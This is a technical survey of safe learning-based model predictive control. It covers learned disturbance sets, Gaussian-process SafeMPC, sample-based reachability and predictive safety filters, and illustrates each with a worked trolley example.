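The simplest remedy is to wait until the new parameters are feasible. At every step, the program solves the planning problem with both the current and the new parameters, and it switches as soon as the problem with the new ones has a solution. Gros and Zanon prove that if the learned set covers all real transitions with probability $\sigma$, the constraints then hold throughout the run with at least that probability. But the system may never reach a state that permits the switch, in which case learning would stop.

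The program can therefore shorten the step after several failed attempts. As the step shrinks, so does the region where only the old problem has a solution. If random disturbances affect every state variable, the system is unlikely to stay in a very thin region forever. Shortening the step can bring the probability that the update never happens arbitrarily close to $1-\sigma$ or below.

When feasibility is a condition of the update, the learner accepts only parameters that guarantee a valid plan at the next step for every disturbance in the new set. It can then update at every step without waiting. Gros and Zanon prove, under similar assumptions, that this condition doesn't permanently block learning either.

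None of this is necessary if the learner changes only the cost. Separately, frequent switching between controllers can keep the system moving even if each one alone would bring it to rest. Gros and Zanon prove that the system comes to rest if every update brings the parameters closer to their final values by at least a fixed factor. Learning from noisy data meets this condition only asymptotically.

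### The probability of a violation

Let $\chi(\theta)$ be the highest probability, over all states and inputs, that the next state falls outside the set the model predicts. The model covers all possible transitions if $\chi(\theta)=0$. Given the data $\mathcal{D}$, the probability that it does is

$$\eta(\mathcal{D})=\Pr\big[\chi(\theta)=0\;\big|\;\mathcal{D}\big].$$

Zanon and Gros prove that, during learning and exploration,

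$$\Pr\big[\exists k:\;g(x_k,u_k)>0\big]\le 1-\eta(\mathcal{D}).$$

If every prediction error lies in the disturbance set, recursive feasibility holds and the system satisfies every constraint. A violation can therefore occur only if the set doesn't cover all transitions, so the probability of a violation is at most the probability of incomplete coverage. This bound may be loose, since an error outside the set often doesn't cause a violation.

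The theorem also assumes that every new error will lie in the hull of the old ones. If that were true, no violations could occur, so the bound is useful only for judging how likely the assumption is to hold. Zanon and Gros concede that the assumption can be rather strong.

The inequality has the form of a high-probability guarantee for the whole run, with $\delta=1-\eta(\mathcal{D})$, but the probability is a degree of belief. If $\eta$ is 99%, the engineer is 99% sure that the set is large enough for every run. If the set is too small, violations could occur in many runs. Zanon and Gros say that $\eta$ is generally difficult to compute, and they don't calculate it for their simulations. They also show that it cannot reach 1 without further assumptions about the system.

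Containing all past errors is only a minimum requirement. Suppose the gusts on the trolley are independent and follow the same continuous distribution. After $n$ gusts, the next one is outside the range of the earlier ones with probability $2/(n+1)$, which is 2% after 99 gusts. If the learned set is always exactly the hull of the past errors, then on average about 4.6 errors fall outside it between steps 101 and 1,000. In this case $\eta$ is zero, because the strongest gust in a finite record is almost certainly weaker than the strongest possible one. The excess may be tiny if the wind is uniform between $-0.1$ and 0.1, since the gap between the hull and the true range then averages 0.002 at each end after 99 gusts, but it could be large if there are rare storms.

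A set with a margin around the hull does better, but the learning objective favors removing that margin wherever a constraint limits performance. A positive $\eta$ therefore requires either a margin that the learner cannot remove or prior knowledge about the disturbances.

### When an error falls outside the set

Suppose the trolley's learned wind bound is 0.08. The next planned position may then be 0.92, and a gust of 0.1 takes the trolley to 1.02, beyond its limit. The program immediately moves each side of the set that the error has crossed:

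$$m_i\leftarrow\max(m_i,\,M_iw_k).$$

The bound becomes 0.1, and the next planned position must stay within 0.9. The trolley's motor is strong enough to reach that range in one step.

The cart 15 centimetres from the end of the rail has violated no limit, but it has no valid plan under the enlarged disturbance set, so a planner with strict limits would return no action. Zanon and Gros therefore relax the limits on future states by amounts $\sigma_i\ge 0$ and add a penalty $\rho^{\top}\sigma_i$ to the objective for each planned step. If $\rho$ is large enough, the planner exceeds a tightened limit only when no valid plan exists. Limits that involve only the input stay strict. The relaxation also keeps the derivatives needed for learning well defined.

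While the planner uses this relaxation, the guarantee doesn't apply. The cart brakes as hard as it can, and whether it stops in time depends on the wind. Zanon and Gros expect safety to return quickly because the set already includes the new error. They consider this temporary loss unavoidable for any method that relies on samples alone.

### Starting with a set that is too large

A learner can also begin with a large set and shrink it. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (2025) assumes that the engineer can supply an outer set containing all disturbances, and fits smaller sets to the measurements during the run. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) also learns the true set online and updates the tube to match. Both draw on the scenario approach, which fits a set to random samples and bounds the probability that a new sample falls outside it. The $2/(n+1)$ for the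 trolley is a simple example of such a bound. A plan that is valid for a large set stays valid for a smaller one inside it, so shrinking does not destroy feasibility, but the fitted set may still exclude a real disturbance.

Past errors can also become outdated when conditions change. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) updates the disturbance model while a drone is training and recomputes the safe sets to allow for wind that changes during the flight.

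A worst-case guarantee can still hold when the model is learned from data, provided the disturbance bound is known. Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control*, start with a set that contains the true parameters of $A$ and $B$ and discard values that are inconsistent with the data. Suppose the trolley's motor has an unknown strength between 0.8 and 1.2, and the wind is at most 0.1. If an input of 0.5 moves the trolley by 0.55, the motor contributed between 0.45 and 0.65, so its strength is at least 0.9. The true value is never discarded, and the constraints hold for every value that remains. How quickly the set shrinks depends on how informative the inputs are.

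*Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (Lei, Siriya and colleagues, 2026) replaces the initial parameter set with a confidence region estimated by least squares. It proves recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction with high probability for linear systems with bounded disturbances. Unlike $\eta(\mathcal{D})$, its confidence level comes from an explicit statistical bound for a finite amount of data.

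### Keeping the learned model out of the constraints

Aswani and colleagues keep the worst-case guarantee because, as described earlier, their learned model affects only the cost. It adds a correction to the nominal model:

$$\tilde z_{i+1}=A\tilde z_i+Bv_i+\mathcal{O}_k(\tilde z_i,v_i).$$

The correction $\mathcal{O}_k$, called the oracle, can come from least squares, a neural network or any other statistical method. The planner runs the same inputs through the nominal and learned models. It chooses the inputs with the lowest cost under the learned model, provided that the nominal model's predictions meet the tightened constraints. These constraints remain linear even when the oracle is nonlinear, so finding a safe plan is still a linear problem even if finding the best plan is hard.

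If the oracle can represent the true error and the data are varied enough, the control law converges in probability to the control law of a planner that uses the true model in its cost. Aswani and colleagues leave open how to ensure that the data are varied enough.

To keep the worst-case guarantee, the controller never relaxes its constraints in response to data. Even if a year of measurements shows no gust above 0.05, the trolley's next planned position must still stay within 0.9. The engineer also has to obtain $\mathbb{W}$, and Aswani and colleagues suggest using the errors left over from fitting the nominal model. Past errors may not cover future ones, but the engineer can settle that question before the run and add a margin that no learner will remove.

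This approach can guarantee robust constraint satisfaction if $\mathbb{W}$ contains every modelling error over all permitted states and inputs, as the theorem requires. Lu and colleagues write that it cannot, because it uses a nominal model, but their objection fails under this condition. When $A$ or $B$ is uncertain, $\mathbb{W}$ may have to be very large, and discarding wrong parameters is then less conservative. Zanon and Gros themselves suggest combining a fixed model, used to ensure safety, with one or more learned models that predict the cost.

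### Learning which parameters are safe

Airaldi and colleagues do without a disturbance set. They run the controller for a whole episode with parameters $\theta$ and record the worst value of each constraint function:

$$y_j(\theta)=\max_{t}\;g_j(x_t,\pi_\theta(x_t)).$$

A negative value means that the episode was safe. A Gaussian process for each constraint then predicts this value for untried parameters, with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$. The learner accepts new parameters only if

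$$\mu_j(\theta)+\Phi^{-1}(\beta)\,s_j(\theta)\le 0\quad\text{for every }j,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the normal distribution. For $\beta=0.9$ it equals about 1.28. Parameters with a predicted value of $-0.2$ pass if the standard deviation is 0.1, but fail if it is 0.2. Because the method checks results instead of predictions, the planner's model can be nonlinear and the learner can adjust it.

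The assurance is much weaker than robust MPC's. The method learns about unsafe parameters partly by running them, and it assumes that safety depends only on $\theta$, so every episode has to repeat the same task from the same start. If no update meets the condition, the program lowers $\beta$ until one does. This happens mostly at the beginning, when data are scarce. Even when $\beta$ is 0.9, the condition applies to each constraint and each episode separately. If episodes were independent and each exactly 90% safe, the chance of completing 50 without a violation would be about 0.5%. In a simulated 50-episode quadrotor task, the two versions of the method had 57% and 64% fewer unsafe episodes than the same learner without the check.

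## What can be proved when the dynamics are modelled with a Gaussian process

With a fixed disturbance set, a dip near one end of the trolley's otherwise level rail forces the planner to keep larger margins along the whole rail. A Gaussian process (GP) instead estimates the error separately for each state and input. Its uncertainty is small near the data and large elsewhere, so the margins can be small where the machine has already been. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues introduced SafeMPC, a robust MPC scheme of this kind, in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) and extended it to reinforcement learning in a 2019 paper.

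### What SafeMPC assumes

The system is the sum of a known prior model $h$, for instance from the laws of mechanics, and an unknown error $g$:

$$x_{t+1}=h(x_t,u_t)+g(x_t,u_t).$$

The error is a fixed function, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. It can therefore represent the effect of a dip in the rail but not of a gust of wind. Noise affects only the measurements from which the learner estimates $g$. The planner starts from the true state, although Koller and colleagues note that it could also start from a small set that contains the state. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to random disturbances by enlarging the predicted sets.

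If $g$ could be any function at all, a measurement at one point would reveal nothing about the next point. The engineer therefore chooses a *kernel* $k(a,a')$, which describes how strongly the errors at two points are related. Here $a=(x,u)$ is a state together with an input. SafeMPC assumes that $g$ is a weighted sum of kernel functions with a bounded norm:

$$g(a)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(a,a_i),\qquad \|g\|_k^2=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(a_i,a_j)\le B_g^2.$$

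Functions of this form make up the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS). The norm measures a function's complexity, and is larger if the function takes larger values or changes more abruptly. The bound $B_g$ limits the size of the error, since $|g(a)|\le B_g\sqrt{k(a,a)}$. With a smooth kernel, it also limits how fast the error can change. The largest rate of change is the *Lipschitz constant* $L_g$.

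The engineer also supplies a backup controller and a safe set, which serves as the terminal set. In the 2018 version, the backup controller must keep the system inside this set. The 2019 version relaxes this condition, as described earlier.

### Predictions and confidence bands

A GP treats the values of $g$ at any finite number of points as jointly normally distributed, with covariances given by the kernel. After each step, the learner subtracts the prior model's prediction from the measured next state. With $n$ such differences $y$ and a noise variance of $\lambda^2$, the prediction $\mu_n$ and its variance $\sigma_n^2$ are

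$$\mu_n(a)=k_n(a)^{\top}(K_n+\lambda^2I)^{-1}y,$$
$$\sigma_n^2(a)=k(a,a)-k_n(a)^{\top}(K_n+\lambda^2I)^{-1}k_n(a).$$

The vector $k_n(a)$ contains the covariances between $a$ and the measured points, and the matrix $K_n$ contains the covariances among the measured points. If the state consists of several numbers, a separate GP models each one.

Suppose $k(a,a)=0.01$ for the trolley, so the standard deviation is 0.1 before any data arrive. The learner then measures an error of 0.06, with a noise standard deviation of 0.02. At the measured point, the GP predicts 0.058 with a standard deviation of 0.020. At a point whose covariance with the measured one is 0.005, it predicts 0.029 with a standard deviation of 0.087. Far away, the prediction is still 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The formula for $\sigma_n$ does not contain $y$, so before running a trial, the planner can work out how much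 it would reduce the uncertainty.

For a safety proof, the planner needs an interval that contains the true error. SafeMPC uses a theorem from statistical learning theory. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $a$ and all $n$,

$$|\mu_{n-1}(a)-g(a)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(a),\qquad \beta_n=B_g+4\lambda\sqrt{\gamma_n+1+\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The first term of $\beta_n$ accounts for the complexity of $g$ and the second for the noise. The *information capacity* $\gamma_n$ is the most information that any $n$ measurements could give about $g$. For many common kernels it grows more slowly than $n$, but computing it exactly is generally intractable. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* replaces $\gamma_n$ with the information in the data actually collected, which is easy to compute.

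Since $\sigma$ is already in the units of the error, $\beta_n$ should not depend on the choice of units. The formula therefore makes sense only if errors are measured in units of the noise, so that $\lambda=1$. Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025) use a version without this restriction in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*. If the noise level in the GP is set correctly, it reads

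$$\beta_n=B_g+\sqrt{\ln\det(I+K_n/\lambda^2)+2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

For the trolley with $B_g=1$, $\delta=0.01$ and one measurement, $\beta$ is about 4.5. The band at the measured point is $\pm0.089$, hardly narrower than the $\pm0.1$ that follows from $B_g$ alone. After 100 measurements at this point, $\beta$ rises to 5.1 but the standard deviation falls to 0.002, so the band narrows to $\pm0.01$.

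The theorem uses the GP's formulas without assuming that $g$ is random. It holds for any $g$ whose norm is at most $B_g$. The probability is over the measurement noise, whereas $\eta(\mathcal{D})$ in the previous section was a degree of belief about the system. Because the band holds for all points and all updates at once, $\delta$ applies to the whole run. The 2019 paper requires the band to hold only at the finitely many points that the planner uses at each step, so other statistical models can replace the GP if their intervals are reliable.

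### From one step to a tube

After the first planned step, the planner no longer knows the exact state, only a set that contains it. SafeMPC describes this set by an ellipsoid with centre $p$ and shape matrix $Q$:

$$\mathcal{E}(p,Q)=\{x:(x-p)^{\top}Q^{-1}(x-p)\le 1\}.$$

For a planned input $u$, the planner has to find an ellipsoid that contains all possible next states. It makes three approximations and bounds the error of each:

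1. It replaces $h$ with its linear approximation around the centre, $h(p,u)+A(x-p)$. For a state at distance $r$ from the centre, this is wrong by at most $\tfrac12L_{\nabla h}r^2$, where $L_{\nabla h}$ limits how fast the slope of $h$ changes.
2. It treats $g$ as constant across the ellipsoid, which adds an error of at most $L_g r$.
3. It replaces the value of $g$ at the centre with the GP's prediction, which adds an error of at most $\beta\sigma(p,u)$.

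Let $r$ now be the largest distance from the centre to any point in the ellipsoid. The $j$-th component of the next state then differs from that of $h(p,u)+A(x-p)+\mu(p,u)$ by at most

$$b_j=\beta\sigma_j(p,u)+\tfrac12L_{\nabla h,j}\,r^2+L_g\,r.$$

The linear part turns the old ellipsoid into a new one with centre $h(p,u)+\mu(p,u)$ and shape matrix $AQA^{\top}$. The errors lie in a box with half-widths $b_j$. If the state consists of $m$ numbers, an ellipsoid with semi-axes $\sqrt m\,b_j$ encloses this box. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the planner encloses it in another one, with shape matrix

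$$Q^+=(1+c^{-1})\,AQA^{\top}+(1+c)\,m\,\mathrm{diag}(b_1^2,\dots,b_m^2).$$

This works for any $c>0$, and the planner uses the value that minimises the trace of $Q^+$. Repeating the calculation from the measured state gives the tube, a sequence of ellipsoids $\mathcal{R}_0,\dots,\mathcal{R}_T$.

As in linear robust MPC, the tube would soon become too wide without feedback. The plan therefore consists of control laws $u_t+K(x-p_t)$, where the engineer fixes $K$ and the planner chooses $u_t$. This feedback changes the matrix $A$ to $A+BK$. Because it also makes the input vary across the ellipsoid, and $g$ depends on the input, the distance $r$ in the error terms is the largest length of the combined vector $(x-p,\,K(x-p))$.

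For the trolley, $h(x,u)=x+u$ is already linear, so the quadratic term disappears. The ellipsoid is an interval of radius $r$. With the correction $-0.5(x-p)$, the combined vector is $\sqrt{1+0.5^2}\approx1.118$ times as long as $x-p$. If $\beta\sigma=0.1$ along the whole plan and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $g$, the radius develops as

$$r^+=(0.5+1.118\,L)\,r+0.1.$$

| Lipschitz constant | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Limit |
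|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L=0$ | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| $L=0.2$ | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| $L=0.6$ | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.70 | none |

The first row gives the tube for a wind of at most 0.1. In the other two, the GP bounds the error at the centre of the interval by 0.1, but the trolley may be elsewhere in the interval, where the error can be larger. Above $L\approx0.45$ the feedback can't offset this extra error, and the tube grows without limit.

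The 2019 paper gives a second calculation, which can make the ellipsoids smaller. It also linearises the GP's prediction, so the predicted slope of $g$ becomes part of $A$. The remaining error terms depend on how fast $\sigma$ and the slopes of $h$ and $\mu$ change, and the engineer can compute these rates because all three functions are known.

The planner finally checks the ellipsoids against the constraints. For a limit $q^{\top}x\le s$, the whole ellipsoid is within the limit if

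$$q^{\top}p+\sqrt{q^{\top}Qq}\le s.$$

For the trolley with $L=0.6$, the interval's centre has to be within 0.3 of the middle after five steps. In linear robust MPC the engineer can compute such margins before the run, but here they depend on $\sigma$, which depends on the plan, so the optimiser can get smaller margins by choosing a route through familiar states. But it has to solve a nonconvex problem, so it may fail to find a plan even when one exists.

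### The algorithm and its proof

At each step, SafeMPC looks for $T$ control laws whose ellipsoids meet all the constraints and whose last ellipsoid lies in the safe set. The objective is free, as before. The system starts in the safe set, and the first stored plan consists of $T$ copies of the backup controller. The program then repeats the following:

1. It tries to solve the planning problem from the current state with the latest GP.
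2. If it finds a plan, it stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise, it removes the first control law from the old plan and appends the backup controller.
3. It applies the first control law of the stored plan, measures the next state and updates the GP.

Suppose the trolley's planner finds a three-step plan at step 10 but no plan at steps 11, 12 and 13. The controller applies the second and third control laws of the step-10 plan at steps 11 and 12. At step 13 the trolley is back in the safe set, and the backup controller takes over until the planner finds a new plan.

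The length of the horizon limits which plans the planner can find. If the safe set is $|x|\le0.5$ and $L=0.6$, the trolley's interval fits inside the safe set after three steps but not after four, when its radius is 0.51. No four-step plan exists until the learner has more data. Halving $\beta\sigma$, for example, would reduce the four-step radius to 0.26. Very short horizons are also restrictive, because the system must stay close enough to the safe set to return within the horizon.

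The safety proof is by induction and assumes that the confidence band holds for every point and every update, which happens with probability at least $1-\delta$. At the start, the system is in the safe set and the backup controller keeps it within the constraints. Now suppose that the stored plan is safe at some step. If the planner finds a new plan at the next step, the new ellipsoids contain the real trajectory, meet the constraints and end in the safe set. If it doesn't, the rest of the old plan is still safe, because the confidence band of the earlier GP used to compute its ellipsoids also holds and $g$ has not changed. The old plan leads to the safe set, where the backup controller takes over. The stored plan is therefore safe at the next step in both cases.

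Koller and colleagues do not prove recursive feasibility. They cannot show that an old plan can be extended past its last ellipsoid with another control law that keeps the next ellipsoid inside the safe set, partly because their safe set need not be invariant. The safety proof doesn't need this property, since the program keeps the old plan whether or not it still solves the new planning problem.

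Updating the model can also break recursive feasibility. Suppose the old GP places the trolley's error between 0 and 0.10, and the updated one places it between 0.06 and 0.12. The new band is narrower, but it includes values above 0.10, which the old plan did not allow for. Dubied and colleagues therefore use the intersection of the bands, here 0.06 to 0.10, which cannot widen as data arrive. Their planner can also combine the predictions of old and new GPs, so it can reproduce the old plan. With these changes, they prove that recursive feasibility holds with high probability during online learning.

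They also replace the ellipsoids with a tube whose size is described by a single number. Before the run, the engineer computes a *contraction metric*, a way of measuring distance under which a feedback controller brings any two trajectories closer together. Computing such a metric is not possible for every system. In their quadrotor simulation, SafeMPC's ellipsoids grew beyond what the computer could handle after about 1 second of a 7.5-second plan.

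### How strong the guarantee is

SafeMPC guarantees safety with high probability, not in the worst case. The plan must be safe for every error function within the confidence band, including the worst one. But the band may not contain the true error function, and then the theorem no longer implies that the system is safe. If all the assumptions hold, this happens with probability at most $\delta$ over the whole run. If $B_g$ is too small, the probability is unknown.

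Koller and colleagues assume that $B_g$ is known. Dubied and colleagues say that tight, rigorous bounds on it are hard to obtain, and suggest estimating a lower bound from data and adding a margin. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the norm from samples.

In their experiments, Koller and colleagues set $\beta=2$ because the theoretical value can be too conservative. For a normal distribution, a band of two standard deviations on either side of the mean contains the true value at any one point with a probability of about 95%. This gives little information about the probability that the band contains the true dynamics at every point throughout the run, so the theorem does not apply to the controller they tested. Dubied and colleagues likewise set $\beta=3$ in their simulation.

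The theorem is also silent on how much the system learns.

### A second trajectory for performance

The ellipsoids show whether the machine can get back to the safe set, but they are a poor basis for estimating costs. In Koller and colleagues' example of a racing car, a plan for emergency braking can be short, but a plan must be much longer to capture how steering before a bend affects the car's speed after it. The ellipsoids also describe everything that could happen, whereas the expected cost depends on what is likely to happen.

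SafeMPC can therefore plan two trajectories at once. The *safety trajectory* has $T$ steps and must meet all the conditions above. The *performance trajectory* has $H$ steps, usually more, and the planner minimises the expected cost along it. Its predictions can come from any approximate model. The two trajectories must share their first action:

$$u_0^{\text{perf}}=u_0^{\text{safe}}.$$

The controller applies this action and then plans both trajectories again. As with the learned cost model of Aswani and colleagues, errors in the performance model do not affect safety. To explore, the controller can maximise the total uncertainty along the performance trajectory. In simulations of a pendulum and a cart-pole system, the second trajectory generally improved the results.

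The simpler method of choosing the best action first and then replacing it with the nearest safe one can fail, as Koller and colleagues show with a small example. A system moves along the integers by $-1$, 0 or 1 per step, and negative positions are unsafe. The cost is $-2$ at position $-1$, $-1$ at position 1 and 0 everywhere else. From position 0, the lowest-cost action leads to $-1$. The nearest safe action is to stay, so the system stays at 0 forever. A planner that accounts for cost and safety together moves to 1, the best safe position.

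### Sampled dynamics instead of ellipsoids

SafeMPC's ellipsoids let $g$ take a different value at every step, even if the state and input are the same. They therefore allow for combinations of errors that no single function could produce. For example, a dip that pulls the trolley to the left once will do so every time, but the ellipsoids also cover cases where it doesn't.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) avoid much of this conservatism in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*. They draw $N$ complete error functions from the GP and simulate the plan with each, keeping the function fixed throughout the simulation. If at least one sample is within $\varepsilon$ of the true function everywhere, the real trajectory stays close to that sample's trajectory.

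The number of samples follows from the probability that a single one is close enough. Prajapat and colleagues prove that this probability is at least

$$q=e^{-(C_D+\phi(\varepsilon))}.$$

The exponent $\phi(\varepsilon)$ describes how rarely a random function from the GP, before any data, stays within $\varepsilon$ of zero. The constant $C_D$ allows for the distance between the true function and the GP's prediction, and the program can compute it from the data and $B_g$. All $N$ samples miss with probability at most $(1-q)^N$. Setting this to $\delta/2$ gives

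$$N\ge\frac{\ln(\delta/2)}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

The other $\delta/2$ covers the possibility that $C_D$ is too small because of measurement noise. For $\delta=0.01$, the planner needs 528 samples if $q$ is 1% and about 53,000 if $q$ is 0.01%. As in SafeMPC, the true function only needs a norm of at most $B_g$ and does not have to be a typical draw from the GP.

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the required number grows like $e^{C(1/\varepsilon)^{d/\nu}}$ for Matérn kernels, a common family that allows fairly rough functions. Here $d$ is the number of inputs to $g$ and $\nu$ describes the kernel's smoothness. It grows more slowly for the very smooth squared-exponential kernel, but still faster than any power of $1/\varepsilon$.

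The remaining error $\varepsilon$ still has to be carried forward step by step, together with any process noise, which Prajapat and colleagues allow if it has a known bound $\bar w$. If $L$ now denotes the Lipschitz constant of the whole system with feedback and the error acts directly on the state, the real state after $k$ steps is within

$$(\varepsilon+\bar w)\,(1+L+\dots+L^{k-1})$$

of the good sample's state. Nobody knows which sample is the good one, so the reachable set consists of balls of this radius around all of them. In the trolley's bad case, where the tube grew by a factor of 1.17 per step, $\varepsilon=0.01$ without noise gives a radius of 0.07 after five steps. The single interval in SafeMPC had a radius of 0.70. The samples' trajectories may be spread out, but only as far as individual functions can actually take the trolley.

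The MPC version looks for one input sequence for which every sample's trajectory meets tightened constraints and ends in a common terminal set. To prove recursive feasibility, Prajapat and colleagues discard samples during the run. After each step, the program predicts every sample's trajectory again from the new state and removes the sample if this prediction differs from the previous one by more than is possible for a good sample. For example, if $\varepsilon=0.01$ and there is no noise, the program removes a sample that predicted a position of 0.62 if the trolley arrives at 0.60. The good sample always remains, and the old plan, shifted by one step, is valid for the remaining samples. The program draws all samples before the run, so it can use new data to remove samples but not to draw better ones.

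In a simulated lane change, the ellipsoids became too large to be useful within 14 steps, while the sampled trajectories covered all 51 steps. The tightest set required 20 million samples, whereas a simulated pendulum needed only 70 for a tolerance of 0.002 and a safety probability of 99.9%. In both cases, Prajapat and colleagues estimated $\phi(\varepsilon)$ by counting how many samples fell within the tolerance, so these numbers depend on that estimate as well as on the theorem. Speed is also an obstacle, since one iteration of the pendulum's optimiser took about 105 milliseconds with a graphics processor, seven times the length of a control step.

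## What can be proved when a safety filter corrects another learner

The schemes described so far build exploration into the planner. Many reinforcement learning programs instead use a neural network that maps the state directly to an input. A safety filter can keep such a learner within the constraints without changing it. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) builds such a filter from MPC. The learner, which could also be a person such as a student driver, proposes an input, and the planner finds the nearest input from which a safe backup plan exists.

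### The predictive safety filter

The system is $x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k;\theta)$. It has no random disturbances, but the engineer knows the parameters $\theta$ only as a probability distribution estimated from data. The planner uses a single estimate $\bar\theta$. If the learner proposes $q_k$, the filter solves

$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{H-1}}\|v_0-q_k\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_0=x_k,\;\;z_{i+1}=f(z_i,v_i;\bar\theta),$$
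$$z_i\in\bar{\mathbb{X}}_i,\quad v_i\in\bar{\mathbb{U}}_i,\quad \mathbb{W}(z_i,v_i)\subseteq\bar{\mathbb{W}}_i,\quad z_H\in\bar{\mathbb{X}}_f.$$

The bars mark tightened limits. Apart from the condition on $\mathbb{W}$, this is the problem that Zanon and Gros use for exploration, without the usual cost $J$. If the proposal is the first step of a valid plan, the filter applies it unchanged.

To tighten the constraints, Wabersich and Zeilinger scale every limit to 1 and lower it to $1-\epsilon_i$ at step $i$, where

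$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

The margin after one step is $\epsilon$. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback could correct deviations from the plan, by reducing their squared size to at most $\rho$ times its previous value in each step. With $K=0.5$, half of the trolley's deviation remains after each step, so $\rho=0.25$. If $\epsilon=0.1$, the margins are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, the same as in the tube. The feedback controller only has to exist, because the filter never uses it. Margins must be much larger when deviations shrink slowly. With $\rho=0.999$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, which Wabersich and Zeilinger use for a pendulum, the margins leave only about 1% of each limit after 50 steps.

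The set $\mathbb{W}(x,u)$ contains the model errors that are plausible at a given state and input. The filter allows a plan only where all these errors are small enough to lie in $\bar{\mathbb{W}}_i$. Suppose the filter tolerates errors of up to 0.05, and the trolley's model may be wrong by 0.02 on the level rail but by 0.1 near the dip. The plan must then avoid the dip. SafeMPC would allow a plan through the dip if the wider tube still met the constraints. The filter's fixed margins make planning about as easy as in ordinary MPC, but they can rule out a crossing that would have been safe.

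The learner can still explore beyond its data if the plausible errors grow only gradually with distance from the measured points. New measurements can then make more of the rail available. The engineer can also choose a lower probability $p$ that $\mathbb{W}$ contains the true errors, which shrinks the set and allows more exploration at a higher risk. At $p=0$, the set can be reduced to the zero error alone, which removes the restriction.

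### A shorter horizon when no plan exists

At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It looks for a plan with the full horizon $H$. If it finds one, it applies the first input.
2. Otherwise, if it last found a full plan $j<H$ steps ago, it solves the problem again with horizon $H-j$ and applies the first input of that plan.
3. If $j\ge H$, it uses the backup controller.

In the earlier example with a three-step plan at step 10 and no full plan afterwards, SafeMPC carries out the rest of the old plan. This filter instead computes a two-step plan at step 11 and a one-step plan at step 12, so it can still follow the learner's proposals as far as the shorter horizon allows.

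A shorter plan exists because feedback can adjust the rest of the old plan to the new state. But a full-length plan may not exist. As in the later version of SafeMPC, the terminal set need not be invariant, so the filter cannot always add a step that ends in that set.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that

$$\Pr\big[x_k\in\mathbb{X}\text{ and }u_k\in\mathbb{U}\text{ for all }k\big]\ge p.$$

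This is a high-probability guarantee for the whole run. It requires the following:

- The filter finds a plan at the start, and the engineer supplies a terminal set and a backup controller.
- A feedback controller exists that corrects small deviations from any plan at the rate $\rho$.
- With probability at least $p$, $\mathbb{W}(x,u)$ contains the true model error at every state and input throughout the run.
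- $\mathbb{W}(x,u)$ changes slowly enough with the state and input, and the tolerated error is small enough, for the chosen $\epsilon$.

The last condition is hard to check because the theorem shows only that a small enough tolerance exists, and Wabersich and Zeilinger concede that the exact bounds may be difficult to compute. They offer tuning rules instead, and for the pendulum they chose the margins by experiment, using systems sampled from the parameter distribution. A filter tuned this way does not automatically have the theorem's guarantee.

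The meaning of $p$ also depends on the model. If $\mathbb{W}$ comes from a probability distribution over $\theta$, then $p$ is a degree of belief, like $\eta(\mathcal{D})$ earlier. This interpretation isn't needed for a GP with a known norm bound.

### A separate filter or a single planner

A separate filter works with any learner, and the engineer can reuse it for another task on the same machine. Keeping a system safe is also generally easier than controlling it well, so the filter's planning problem is simpler. A planner that handles cost and safety together, such as SafeMPC with two trajectories, needs a model that predicts the cost of its actions, but it can choose the best of the safe actions it finds.

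The nearest safe action can be a poor one. In Koller and colleagues' example on the integers, the system stays at 0 instead of moving to 1. They also warn that a learner detached from its filter may keep pushing the system towards the constraints, which may make it oscillate.

Part of the difficulty is that the filter minimises only the current correction. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, define an ideal filter that minimises the total correction over all future time:

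$$\min_{v(\cdot)}\int_0^\infty\|v(t)-q(t)\|\,dt.$$

This is rarely practical, because the filter does not have the future proposals, which may depend on random exploration or a human operator. A filter that accounts only for the current proposal may let the cart accelerate towards the end of the rail until only full braking can stop it, even though a small correction earlier might have been enough.

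Oscillation is worst in a simple filter that hands control to a backup controller only at the edge of a safe set. Wabersich and colleagues show this on an inverted pendulum. The filter kept the pendulum within its limits, but the motor input jumped back and forth near the edge of the safe set, which covered only a small part of the permitted states.

### Proposals that all have the same effect

Suppose the trolley's learner proposes 0.4 at $x=0.7$ and the filter applies 0.2 instead. The learner can record 0.2 and treat the filter as part of its policy, or record 0.4 and treat the filter as part of the environment. If it records 0.4, the cost it observes is correct for that input only while the filter is in place. Without the filter, 0.4 could take the trolley to 1.2.

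Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, prove that the best achievable performance is the same either way. For some algorithms with random policies, even the updates are identical. But both approaches suffer from what they call *action aliasing*, where many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action.

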